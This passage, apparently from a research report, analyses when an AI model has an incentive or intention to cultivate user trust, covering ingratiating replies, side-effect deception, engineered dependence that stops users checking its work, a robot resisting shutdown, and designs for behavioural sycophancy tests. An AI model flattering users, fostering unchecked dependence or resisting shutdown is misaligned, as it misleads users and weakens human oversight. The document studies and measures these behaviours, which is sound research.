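| Real probability that the user is trusting | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The ingratiating reply now scores higher, 1.07 to 1.05, and the user's real trust reaches 0.9. The assistant has no instrumental control incentive on trust, since changing trust would not change its score. Yet users end up exactly as trusting as they were with the assistant that sought their trust, in return for a 2-point improvement in the success rate.

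Carey's *impact incentive* covers such cases, because it counts side effects as well as means to utility. The definition needs a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c$. There is an impact incentive on trust if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves trust further than $c$ from its baseline value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(T^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, T^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c.$$

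Suppose the candid reply is the baseline, and the distance counts as 1 whenever the optimal reply leaves the user in a different state. In the example where a ten-sided die determines trust, the two replies lead to different states on rolls of 7, 8 and 9, so the expected distance is 0.3. The assistant has an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.3. In the original example, where trust was fixed, the candid reply was optimal, so the distance was zero. If the baseline is instead to send nothing, which leaves trust at 0.5, even the candid reply has an impact of 0.1.

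The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is much easier to meet than the one for an instrumental control incentive. A diagram permits an impact incentive on trust if and only if chains of arrows lead from the reply to both trust and utility, whether or not any lead from trust to utility. If no chain reaches trust, every policy leaves trust the same, and if none reaches utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline. When both chains exist, one can build a model in which trust and utility both copy the reply, so an agent cannot maximise utility without changing trust. Almost any useful assistant meets this criterion, because its replies affect both its reward and people's trust in it.

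Deception can be a side effect too. Ward and colleagues adapt an example from Paul Christiano in which an AI predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault. The AI is rewarded only for accuracy. It can give the diamond's position in coordinates too precise for its human operator to understand, or say plainly whether the diamond is there, which earns no reward. It gives the coordinates, and the operator can only guess. The operator's belief does not affect the AI's reward. But the operator acts differently than they would if they could see the diamond, so the case counts as deception under Ward and colleagues' definition, though many people would call it unhelpful rather than deceptive. Holding the operator's belief fixed when computing the reward would change nothing, because the reward never depended on that belief.

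A developer who wants to limit the effect itself can add an *impact measure*, a penalty for moving a variable away from its baseline. In the fuller-information example, with the candid reply as the baseline, a penalty of only 0.07 per unit of distance would be enough to make the assistant candid again. But the objective then depends on trust again. As Carey notes, the penalty gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable, because the agent gains by keeping the variable near its baseline. An assistant that had become more reliable could score better by sounding less sure, so that users did not notice the improvement.

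Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the worry is deliberate manipulation, and impact measures when the developer knows how the variable should behave and wants to prevent any drift. Impact measures have a practical advantage, because a developer can compare the distribution of trust under two policies without working out what any one user would have felt under the other policy, so randomly assigning users to assistants that follow each policy would supply the data.

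### When trust and something else move together

The fuller-information example assumed that good mood, rather than trust, made users say more. A developer would have to learn this from data in which mood and trust nearly always rise together. If trust is the cause, the extra success comes from users' trust, and holding trust fixed should remove it.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt relate the limits of their method to a problem that Armstrong and Gorman described in 2021, involving variables with *mutual information*, where knowing one helps to predict the other. In Armstrong and Gorman's example, a mobile game chooses an opponent for each new player and earns money when the player buys weapons. A plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword are equally good, but a player who loses to someone with the flashy sword overrates it and buys one. A developer can remove the benefit of choosing such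 an opponent by scoring each match on the purchases the player would make with their original ranking of the weapons. With that ranking, the player would buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent the game chose.

If an equally expensive mace replaces the flashy sword, watching an opponent use the mace changes the player's ranking and also teaches the player how to fight with one. To score this match, the system must consider a player who has learned to use a mace but still ranks it no higher than the sword, and predict what that player would buy. It has never seen such a player, and its data fit equally well with ranking determining purchases or with skill determining them. A system that learned that skill determines purchases would predict that the player buys the mace, and would keep matching new players against mace-wielders as if the developer had changed nothing.

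The same could happen with trust. Suppose that every candid reply in the training data left users wary and in a neutral mood, and every ingratiating reply left them trusting and in a good mood. If the system attributes the fuller information to mood, it predicts that an ingratiating reply to a wary user would succeed 82% of the time, but if it attributes the information to trust, it predicts 70%. Ingratiation is the better reply under the first prediction and candour is better under the second, and more of the same data wouldn't show which prediction is right.

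In practice some flattered users would stay wary, but they would be unusual. They might be experts who ignore the praise and describe their problems in detail anyway. An assistant that relied on them to estimate the missing case would be basing its replies to everyone else on a small, unrepresentative group.

Farquhar and colleagues, two of whom helped to define the instrumental control incentive, accept that an agent without the incentive may still systematically affect the variable as a side effect. That is a fair defence of the definition, which covers only what an agent gains by influencing a variable, not whether the variable is safe, but it is a weaker defence of the training method. If the system can predict its reward from something that always accompanies trust, it may learn to behave just as it would if trust were its goal, and removing the incentive will not have made users any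 better off.

The developer could fix more variables. With mood fixed as well as trust, the ingratiating reply goes back to solving 70% of tasks and scores 0.95, so the candid reply scores higher. But the assistant then also loses any reason to put users at ease so that they can explain what they need. If the developer kept finding new routes and fixing them, the assistant would have less and less to optimise. In the game, this would end with choosing opponents at random, which is simpler than any of these methods but earns less money.

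### Whether trust resists unintended influence

Carey says a path-specific objective is enough provided the variable is robust to unintentional influence. Farquhar and colleagues call such a variable *stable*. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but stays shut when fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They note that a developer can prove a variable unstable with one example of natural behaviour that does harm, but proving it stable is an unsolved problem.

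Political preferences may be fairly stable, because people meet influences from many directions and can think critically about them. Trust in a particular assistant is less protected, because most of what users know about the assistant comes from its own replies, and they seldom hear anyone argue the other side.

The experiments on sycophancy also count against stability. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the AI more after a single flattering reply than after a critical one. Trust responds to the reply, whatever the assistant's reason for sending it, so an assistant that became warmer only because warm replies get fuller answers would probably gain trust in the same way. Naveed and Fain found that extra flattery brought no significant gain, which is somewhat reassuring because trust may be less sensitive once an assistant is as agreeable as people expect.

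Whether the unintended change does harm depends on what causes it. If an assistant with no incentive on trust solves more problems, and users trust it more because they see the results, most people would welcome that side effect. Trust could be stable in this sense when it mainly follows performance that users can check. It is much less likely to be stable when users judge an answer by its tone before they know whether it works, because a tone that helps slightly with the task can raise trust far more than the assistant's reliability. This happens in the fuller-information example, where success rises by 2 percentage points and the share of trusting users rises by 30. When users judge answers this way, a developer who has removed the incentive still has to measure their trust and compare it with how often the assistant is right.

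## From an incentive to an intention

With $w = 0.2$, the assistant in the two-reply example has an instrumental control incentive on trust, yet it sends the candid reply, which wins less trust than the ingratiating one. The incentive is a fact about the situation, since any agent that chose optimally there would gain or lose something through trust. Whether this assistant chose its reply *because of* trust depends on its policy, its beliefs and what else it could have done.

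An agent intends to influence a variable if its effect on that variable is part of why it chose its policy over an alternative. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turned this idea into a test that an analyst can calculate.

### The test for intention

People who do something to get a result lose their reason to do it if the result will happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow without her, she would not water them.

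To apply this to an agent, take the policy $\pi$ that it chose and an alternative $\pi'$. Then work out how good the alternative would have been if it had had the chosen policy's effect on some set of variables $Z$. The set passes the test if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{Z_\pi}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U],$$

where $Z_\pi$ stands for the values that those variables take under $\pi$. The agent intends to influence the variables in $Z$ if $Z$ passes and no smaller set drawn from it does.

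The condition about smaller sets keeps side effects from counting as intended. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis gains only from Rufus's death, that death passes the test by itself, so he did not intend to kill Sibella. If we instead assume that he gains 50 units of utility from each death, and ignore the risk of prison, he would still plant the bomb if either victim were going to die anyway, because he would gain 50 from the other's death. Neither death passes alone, but the pair does, so he intended both.

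Carey also states explicitly that the alternative must be worse than the chosen policy to begin with. Otherwise the agent needed no reason to prefer the policy it chose.

The incentive's definition holds the agent's policy fixed and varies the trust that comes with it, while the test for intention varies the policy and holds the trust fixed. The two give different answers in the two-reply example.

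| $w$ | Reply sent | Its utility | Other reply's utility | Other reply with the sent reply's trust | Intends trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Candid | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | No |
| 0.2 | Candid | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | No |
| 1/3 | Either | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 if candid sent, 1.10 if ingratiating sent | No |
| 0.5 | Ingratiating | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.25 | Yes |

With $w = 0.5$, the assistant sends the ingratiating reply, which has a utility of 1.15. If the candid reply gained as much trust, its utility would be $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.25$, and the assistant would send the candid reply instead. The assistant therefore intended to influence trust, and the trust it gained is cultivated.

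With $w = 0.2$, the assistant sends the candid reply, which yields 0.92, rather than the ingratiating one, which yields 0.88. If the ingratiating reply won only as much trust as the candid one, it would yield even less, $0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.82$. Trust was therefore a reason against sending the candid reply, so the assistant did not intend to influence trust, although the incentive is present. It intended to solve the task, because an ingratiating reply that solved as many tasks as the candid one would yield 0.98, and the assistant would have sent that instead.

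At $w = 1/3$ the replies tie. The incentive remains, but the assistant has no reason to prefer either reply, so it intends nothing by its choice. When the only alternative is the other reply, the intention to influence trust appears at the point where the behaviour changes.

Carey also proposes the reverse test, which he calls *subtractive* intent. It checks whether the chosen policy would do no better than the alternative if it lost only its effect on the variable. At $w = 0.5$, an ingratiating reply with the same trust as the candid reply yields 1.00, which is below the candid reply's 1.10, so the two tests agree. They always agree about a single variable when the utility is the sum of its parts.

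The original and subtractive tests can give different results when trust makes help more effective. Suppose an assistant gives correct advice and wins the user's trust, while silence would do neither. All trusting users follow the advice but only half of wary users do, and the assistant scores 1 when a user follows it. Without the trust, the reply still scores 0.5 on average, compared with 0 for silence. Without the advice, it scores 0. Under the subtractive test, the assistant intended only to give the advice. Under the original test, it intended both, because silence would match the reply's score only if the user somehow got the advice and trusted the assistant anyway. The original test seems better here, because trust doubles the advice's average score.

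### Particular outcomes in particular settings

A test on variables can show that a surgeon intended to influence whether a patient lives, but not which result the surgeon wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step: the agent intends the outcome with the highest expected utility among those it thinks its action might produce. A surgeon who removes part of a lung to treat cancer intends the cure, even if the patient dies.

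Ward and colleagues found that this step can pick out the wrong outcome. In their example, a recommender earns reward when a user keeps watching, and some users fall asleep with the app running. If a sleeping user is the best outcome for the recommender, the second step implies that it intended the user to fall asleep, even though it cannot cause this, and that it did not intend the ordinary viewing that its addictive videos produced.

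Their own definition applies the test to particular outcomes in particular *settings*, meaning particular values of the exogenous variables. The analyst fixes a variable at the value it has under the chosen policy in some settings and lets it respond normally in the rest. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{Z_\pi \mid W}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U],$$

where $W$ is the collection of settings in which the analyst fixes the variables. The outcome and the setting must belong to $Z$ and $W$, and neither collection may contain anything the result does not need. Fixing an outcome that would have happened under every policy changes nothing, so the minimality condition removes it. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something that, on its own understanding, it cannot affect.

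Two of their examples show what the definition includes. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if the money were coming anyway. He knew the fire would destroy the car, but he did not intend that, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. In the other example, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee gets the beans, works the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. It intends all of these steps, because it could skip any that would happen without its effort.

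Trust is often like the espresso machine. In the earlier comparison of evidence and flattery, presentation worked only through what users believed, so both assistants, including the honest one, intended to influence trust.

In the two-reply example with $w = 0.5$, the assistant intentionally causes the user's trust only in the settings where the ten-sided die lands on 7, 8 or 9, because only the ingratiating reply wins trust on those rolls. On lower rolls the user would have trusted the assistant anyway, and on a 10 neither reply wins trust.

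This precision can make the verdict depend on details that experiments cannot reveal, a problem Ward and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the ingratiating reply instead leaves the user trusting on every roll except 1. All the probabilities stay the same, but on a roll of 1 the user now trusts the assistant after the candid reply and not after the ingratiating one. At $w = 0.3$ the assistant sends the candid reply, which yields 0.98 against 0.97 for the ingratiating reply. If the user were trusting on a roll of 1 whatever the assistant sent, the ingratiating reply would yield 1.00. So the assistant intentionally causes trust on that roll under the new rule, but never does under the old one. No experiment that varies the replies could reveal which rule is true, the same difficulty as with the lawn and the sprinkler. The test on whole variables avoids this difficulty here. Under either rule,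 an ingratiating reply with the candid reply's probability of trust yields 0.88, so by this test the assistant did not intend to influence trust.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention and the instrumental control incentive have the same graphical criterion, which is a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. A correct diagram can therefore rule out both, but it cannot distinguish between them.

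### What the agent believes

Unlike an incentive, which depends on how the world actually works, an intention depends on how the agent thinks it works. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a well-known philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend it when he hit the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

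An assistant can also have the intention without the incentive. Suppose that $w = 0.5$ and the assistant believes the usual figures, but praise doesn't actually affect its users' trust, which has probability 0.6 after either reply. There is then no incentive on trust, because the choice of reply doesn't change it. The assistant still sends the ingratiating reply in order to win trust, but fails. Conversely, if an assistant's praise raises trust but the assistant has no notion of this effect, it does not intend it.

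To calculate an intention, we therefore need the agent's own causal model and utility, whereas for the incentive we need the real ones. In an invented example we can write both down. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition for cases where nobody can, which the next section covers.

### What the agent could have done instead

What someone intended depends on the alternatives their action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call these alternatives the *reference set* and let the analyst choose them. Their example of a philanthropist shows why the choice matters. Daniel can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or one that supports two schools and five clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1 and pays 1 in overheads either way, so he picks the first. If the five schools were going to be supported anyway, he would switch to the second programme,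 so compared with that programme he intended to help only schools. He intended to help both schools and clinics when the alternative is doing nothing, which is the more natural description.

The choice matters just as much for trust. If the assistant can also send nothing, that option solves no tasks and leaves trust at 0.5.

| Reply sent | Compared with the other reply | Compared with silence | Compared with both |
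|---|---|---|---|
| Candid ($w = 0.2$) | Intends to solve the task | Intends to solve the task and win trust | Intends to solve the task |
| Ingratiating ($w = 0.5$) | Intends to win trust | Intends to solve the task and win trust | Intends to win trust |

The candid assistant's trust counts as incidental when the alternative is ingratiation and as cultivated when the alternative is silence. If the task were going to be solved anyway, silence would yield $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$, and the assistant would still prefer its reply, at 0.92, because it raises trust from 0.5 to 0.6. The same holds for any positive $w$. But if sending a reply carried a penalty of as little as 0.03, the reply would yield only 0.89, less than silence. Solving the task would then be reason enough to reply, and the assistant would no longer intend to win trust.

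The trust-seeking accounting assistant is in a similar position. When its answers are compared with a worse one that would have won less trust, it intended to gain trust all year, although it gave the same answers as the task-only assistant.

Daniel's case suggests comparing the assistant's reply with silence, which tests whether trust was among the assistant's reasons to help at all. A user would most want to know whether the assistant gave up some help to gain trust, and comparing the reply with the most helpful one available tests that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the default action and whatever society regards as the moral choice in the set of alternatives, and accept that people may disagree about what belongs in it. An analyst who reports an intention should therefore say which alternatives were used.

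The choice of variables can also hide an intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who wants both good grades and the job that good grades will bring. If she were going to get the grades anyway, the job would follow and she would not study. The grades alone pass the test, so by this test she did not intend to get the job. The same happens if users trust an assistant exactly when it solves their task, and the utility is still $S + wT$. When the alternative is a useless reply, the assistant intends only to solve the task by this test, however large $w$ is, because trust follows from solving it.

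As a remedy in the student's case, they suggest giving the satisfaction of good grades its own variable. An analyst could likewise separate the assistant's credit for a solved task from the solving itself. The credit alone is then worth 1 and the trust alone $w$, so only the two together match the reply's full $1 + w$. The assistant now intends to gain trust for any positive $w$, even though only the number of nodes has changed and the assistant itself is the same.

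### Effects that an agent foresees but does not want

Bob knew that his fire would destroy Alice's car. Calling the damage unintentional is correct under the definition, but it would not satisfy Alice, and it might not satisfy a court. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from the law for this reason. Ward and colleagues summarise the seven requirements that he sets for a definition:

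1. The agent foresaw the result as an effect of its action.
2. The result need not have been likely. A bad shot who aims from far away and happens to hit still intended to hit.
3. What the agent could foresee depends on its own view of the world.
4. The agent need not have succeeded.
5. An agent that intends an end also intends the steps needed to reach it.
6. An agent can indirectly intend a side effect that it did not want.
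7. An agent intends the results of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

The fifth has a counterpart in English case law. A court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

Ward and colleagues' definition meets every requirement except the sixth, because they set out to capture only *direct intent*, which covers what an agent aims at and the means it uses. The sixth requirement concerns what lawyers call *oblique intent*. Their standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want the passengers to die but knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. In Ashton (2021), *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, the bomber values the payout at 100 and a day's shopping at 1. He would go shopping instead of planting the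 bomb if the payout were coming anyway, but not if only the deaths were, so he directly intended the payout and not the deaths. English courts can nevertheless convict such a person of murder if death was a virtual certainty and he knew it.

Ashton turns this into a definition with a threshold $C$, such as 0.9. An agent that directly intends one result obliquely intends another if it believes either that

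- the other result has a probability above $C$ given its action, or
- the other result has a probability above $C$ given its action and the success of its aim.

The second condition deals with unreliable bombs. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they will certainly die if the plan works.

Suppose an assistant earns reward only for solved tasks. It can correct a user's spreadsheets itself, which solves 80% of the problems, or explain the corrections, which solves 75%. It does the work itself, predicting a 95% chance that the user will come to depend on it and stop checking what it does as a result. If the user were going to become dependent either way, explaining would still solve only 75%, so the assistant would make the same choice. It therefore did not directly intend the dependence. With a threshold of 0.9, it obliquely intended the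 dependence, because the probability it predicted was above that threshold.

Ashton expects oblique intent to be easier for a court to establish because this definition does not refer to the agent's utility, so nobody has to work out what the algorithm was aiming at. He also thinks that algorithms are more likely to do harm as a side effect than as a goal. But the definition requires a prediction, and some systems make none. For example, the assistant that looked up the value of each reply in a table made no predictions about trust, so it did not intend trust either directly or obliquely.

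The first condition is also too broad, because it does not compare the action with any alternative. If a user was already 95% likely to depend on the assistant, that dependence would count as obliquely intended even if the assistant's reply made no difference to it. Ashton notices a mild form of this problem, which is that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. English jury directions avoid the problem by requiring that the harm be a *result* of the defendant's actions, and an analyst should add the same requirement.

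### Whether foreseen trust is merely incidental

This report calls the dependence in the spreadsheet example incidental because it played no part in why the assistant acted. One reason to distinguish incidental from intended dependence is that the distinction helps predict behaviour. If the user began to check the spreadsheets again, an assistant that had intended the dependence would have a reason to discourage the checking, but this one would not. If a developer raised the success rate of explanations from 75% to 81%, the assistant would start to explain, and the dependence would end without any mention of it in the objective.

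Oblique intent may also be too broad. A competent assistant that understands people will expect them to trust it, as a good doctor expects patients to. If foreseeing trust counted as cultivating it, every such assistant would cultivate trust, and the term would no longer distinguish the two accounting assistants. The law avoids this problem because it applies oblique intent to harms. Trust is not in itself a harm, so oblique intent fits only trust that the assistant expects to exceed its own reliability, or dependence that leaves the user worse off.

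Such trust is arguably not *merely* incidental, because the assistant had a choice. It knew what would happen to the user and carried on, although it could have explained the corrections, which would have lowered its score by 5 percentage points. Ethicists who excuse foreseen harm usually do so under the *doctrine of double effect*, which allows an action with a bad side effect only if the good effects outweigh it. An objective that counts only solved tasks gives the assistant no reason to weigh the harm against the good.

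Whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect also depends partly on how the analyst chooses the model's variables. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the person intended only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intended to kill him if one variable covers both. Similarly, a developer could model "the user accepts this correction" and "the user stops checking" as separate variables and describe the second as a side effect, even though the two may be hard to separate in real users.

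Ashton reports a proposed exception, under which people do not obliquely intend a result if their purpose is to avoid it. For example, a father who throws his child from the window of a burning house knows that the fall will cause serious injury, but his purpose is to save the child from something worse. An assistant that lets someone in a crisis rely on it while persuading them to see a doctor might have a similar defence if its purpose is to leave them less dependent in the end, a purpose the spreadsheet assistant does not have.

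Much of the disagreement comes from using "intent" both to describe an agent's reasons and to assign responsibility. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never been just a description of what is in someone's mind, and that courts use it to allocate blame and manage risk. On that view, a finding of oblique intent means that someone should be held responsible for the dependence, not that the dependence was one of the assistant's reasons. Since an assistant cannot be punished, that would have to be a person or a company. Ashton suggests that a clear definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for their owners to plead ignorance. A developer who could read the 95% prediction and left the objective unchanged would have foreseen the dependence too.

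## Testing a trained model by holding trust fixed

An analyst cannot calculate a trained language model's intentions directly, because nobody can extract a causal model or a utility from it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition of intention that relies only on behaviour. The analyst guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. If it does, bringing about that outcome was at least part of the agent's reason for acting.

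### The behavioural definition

The definition represents an agent as a *policy oracle*, written $\Gamma$, which gives the policy the agent would follow in its ordinary situation and under every possible intervention. Let $M$ be the model of the ordinary situation and $\pi = \Gamma(M)$ the policy the agent follows there. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if

$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma\big(M_{Z_{\pi \mid W}}\big).$$

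The right-hand side is the policy the agent would follow if, in the settings $W$, the variables in $Z$ were certain to take the values they have under $\pi$. $Z$ and $W$ must meet the same conditions as in the definition based on the agent's beliefs. The formula contains no utility, so an analyst can apply it without knowing the agent's objective.

In the two-reply example, this definition gives the same answers as the one based on beliefs. With $w = 0.5$, the assistant would switch from ingratiation to candour if the user would trust it just as much anyway, so it behaviourally intended to win trust. With $w = 0.2$, it would stay candid, so it did not behaviourally intend to win trust.

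Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural intention coincides with subjective intention, the kind that depends on the agent's beliefs, under two assumptions:

1. The agent is optimal under every intervention.
2. The agent prefers its policy to an alternative only if that policy gives strictly higher utility.

The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing what a policy already achieves does not change that policy's utility. If the agent switches to an alternative once the outcome is guaranteed, the alternative must now be at least as good as the original policy, because the agent is optimal. This is the condition for subjective intention. Conversely, suppose the guarantee makes the alternative at least as good. An optimal agent switches if the alternative is now better and, by the second assumption, it also switches if the two are equal.

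Both assumptions can fail. An assistant with $w = 0.5$ might fail to adapt when told that trust is guaranteed and keep flattering the user, for a utility of 1.15 instead of 1.25. The test would then miss a real intention. If the objective rewards only trust, both replies are equally good once trust is guaranteed, and an assistant that breaks ties by repeating its earlier choice would also keep flattering.

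Without the assumptions, the definition is also very broad. A thermostat that turns the heating off when someone lights a fire could count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition may cover many kinds of system, and say it suits a system better the more closely it resembles a utility maximiser.

### The first demonstrations

Ward and colleagues first applied the definition to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to collect a coin. One agent, trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, still ran to the end of the level when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, so it intended to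 get the coin. Both agents run right and collect the coin on the original levels, just as the two accounting assistants gave the same answers for a year.

A full test would check every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, but Ward and colleagues say this is infeasible. Their shorter version shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

The next test used GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Because its advice changed once help was on the way, GPT-4 had, by the definition, intended its first answer to make the user seek help.

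In another demonstration, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user had suggested an apple. In a second version, GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first, then towards "banana" once the user had said "monkey". Under the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as an intermediate step, and a model would likewise intend to gain the user's trust if trust were a step towards a high rating.

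The last demonstration gives a doubtful result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it refused when the user already had that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named them, in which case the added sentence corrected its understanding of the situation and the definition attributes to it an intention it never had. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the mention of C-4 led it to weigh avoiding harm more heavily and being helpful less, in which case it may have intended to instruct the user. A sentence about trust could create the same ambiguity,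 because it might give the model new information about the user or change which of its goals matters most.

The GPT-4 results are single demonstrations, and they do not measure how often the test gives the wrong answer.

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the test on a larger scale. They used GPT-4 to write 669 questions, each with two helpful or harmless responses, one neutral response and two bad ones. After the model chose a good response, they told it that the outcome of that response had already happened and asked again. They counted the outcome as intended if the model switched to the other good response or the neutral one. On the helpfulness questions, GPT-4 scored 92% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%.

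A model that picked at random would also score 16%, since it would have a two-in-five chance of a suitable choice each time. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose to 71% when its prompt included two worked examples, so its low score without them came mostly from failing to adapt its answers in the way the test required. The theorem's first assumption rules out this kind of failure.

A further 915 scenarios tested whether models would take a slightly unethical step when it served a goal, such as spreading rumours about a superior whose job the user wanted. A model scored if it chose the ordinary action at first and the unethical one after being told it would help. GPT-4 scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from random choices. But it chose the ordinary action first in 82% of scenarios and then switched in about a third of those, whereas random choices would give 50% for both. A test for trust should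 therefore report the replies before and after the change separately.

These figures measure how often the test attributes intentions. To find out how often it is wrong, researchers would need models whose reasons they already knew, such as pairs trained with and without a reward for trust.

### A test for trust

Suppose a user shares a spreadsheet that contains a wrong formula, says they are proud of it and asks for comments. The tester first checks that the model can find the mistake, because a model that misses it might praise the work sincerely. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a similar check, keeping only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the answer options were swapped. For the spreadsheet, the tester could ask the model about the same file but say it was made by someone who will never see the reply.

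The tester then compares the model's ordinary reply with its replies when the prompt also includes one of the following facts.

| Added fact | Example | Effect on the diagram | Other effects it may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust is already settled | The user has decided to rely on the assistant and will not reconsider | Trust has the same value whatever the reply | The user may seem more experienced |
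| Trust cannot change | The user will never learn which system wrote the reply | No arrow from reply to trust in this assistant | The exchange may look like a test |
| Trust is irrelevant | The user is closing the account and will not be in contact again | No path from trust to later reward | The work may seem less important |

With $w = 0.5$, the assistant in the two-reply example would become candid in all three cases. The candid reply would score 1.25 against the other reply's 1.15 if trust were settled at 0.9, 1.05 against 0.95 if trust could not move from 0.5, and 0.80 against 0.70 if trust were irrelevant.

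The level at which the tester holds trust matters when trust affects how well a reply works. The thorough reply described earlier works very well for trusting users but badly for wary ones, while the quick fix works fairly well for both. If 80% of users trust the assistant whatever it sends, an assistant that cares only about solving tasks sends the thorough reply. If the tester says that this user is wary and always will be, the assistant switches to the quick fix. The reply changed because the tester lowered trust, even though the assistant never had a reason to influence it. The tester should therefore state the level of trust that the original reply would have produced.

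Telling the model that it will have no later contact with the user removes only the later benefits of trust. Trust is still useful if the model's objective rewards the rating for the present reply, or if the user must believe the advice to act on it. So if ingratiation falls when trust is held fixed but not when contact is about to end, trust probably serves a purpose within the present exchange.

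The tester should record how much evidence the model gives as well as how much it flatters. An honest assistant may explain its corrections partly so that the user will believe them, and it could leave out the explanation for a user who is sure to follow its advice. The behavioural definition would count this difference as an intention to gain trust, even though the assistant never flattered either user.

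If the model flatters just as much in every version, it is probably not doing so to gain trust. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that language models in general go along with users because that is the simplest way to satisfy their training objective, not as a social strategy to ingratiate themselves. Such a model would have no reason to become candid when trust was fixed, so the test can provide evidence for or against this account.

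### Controls

Almost any added text can change what a model writes, so a changed reply does not by itself show that trust was the reason. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that some models agreed with users more even when the added context was synthetic rather than from the user. The tester therefore needs a control sentence of the same length that is unrelated to trust, such as a statement that the user has already chosen a font. A second control could mention trust without holding the user's trust in the assistant fixed, for example by saying that the user has already decided whether to trust their bank.

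*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that this test could follow. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points and added one of three sentences: one recommending the model's second-choice action, one supporting its first choice, or a neutral one of similar form that named no action. The less confident the model was in its first choice, the more easily the contrary sentence changed that choice (a rank correlation of −0.42). A test for trust is likewise most sensitive when the model is nearly undecided between candour and flattery, but irrelevant wording may also have more effect then.

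Paraphrases help separate the effect of a fact from the effect of its wording. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person. *SyPS* (2026) measures sycophancy under several framings, including a user who claims to be completely sure and an instruction against sycophancy, and compares each with a neutral prompt. The tester could write each fact about trust in several ways and require that most versions reduce ingratiation.

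Paraphrasing does not help if the fact itself justifies a different reply. *BASIL* (2025) points out that in sycophancy tests generally, a changed prompt may contain valid evidence, so a changed answer can be a rational update. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years may well need less encouragement than a newcomer. The tester can reduce this problem by describing the user's experience and mood identically in every version.

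Language models can also give different replies to the same prompt. Ward, Yang and colleagues had the models choose their most likely answer, which limits this variation but hides how close the decision was. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reran its questions under alternative prompts with ten trials each. Ten trials would be too few to test a model on a single spreadsheet. If the model flattered in 50% of ordinary replies and 40% of those where trust was settled, the standard error of the difference would be about 22 percentage points. The tester would need roughly 385 independent replies per version for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

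Finally, the tester must decide in advance how to measure ingratiation. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes four measures from a benchmark called ELEPHANT: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing and taking the user's side in a moral conflict. A tester who tried four independent measures and reported whichever one changed would have about a 19% chance of a false positive, compared with 5% for a single measure.

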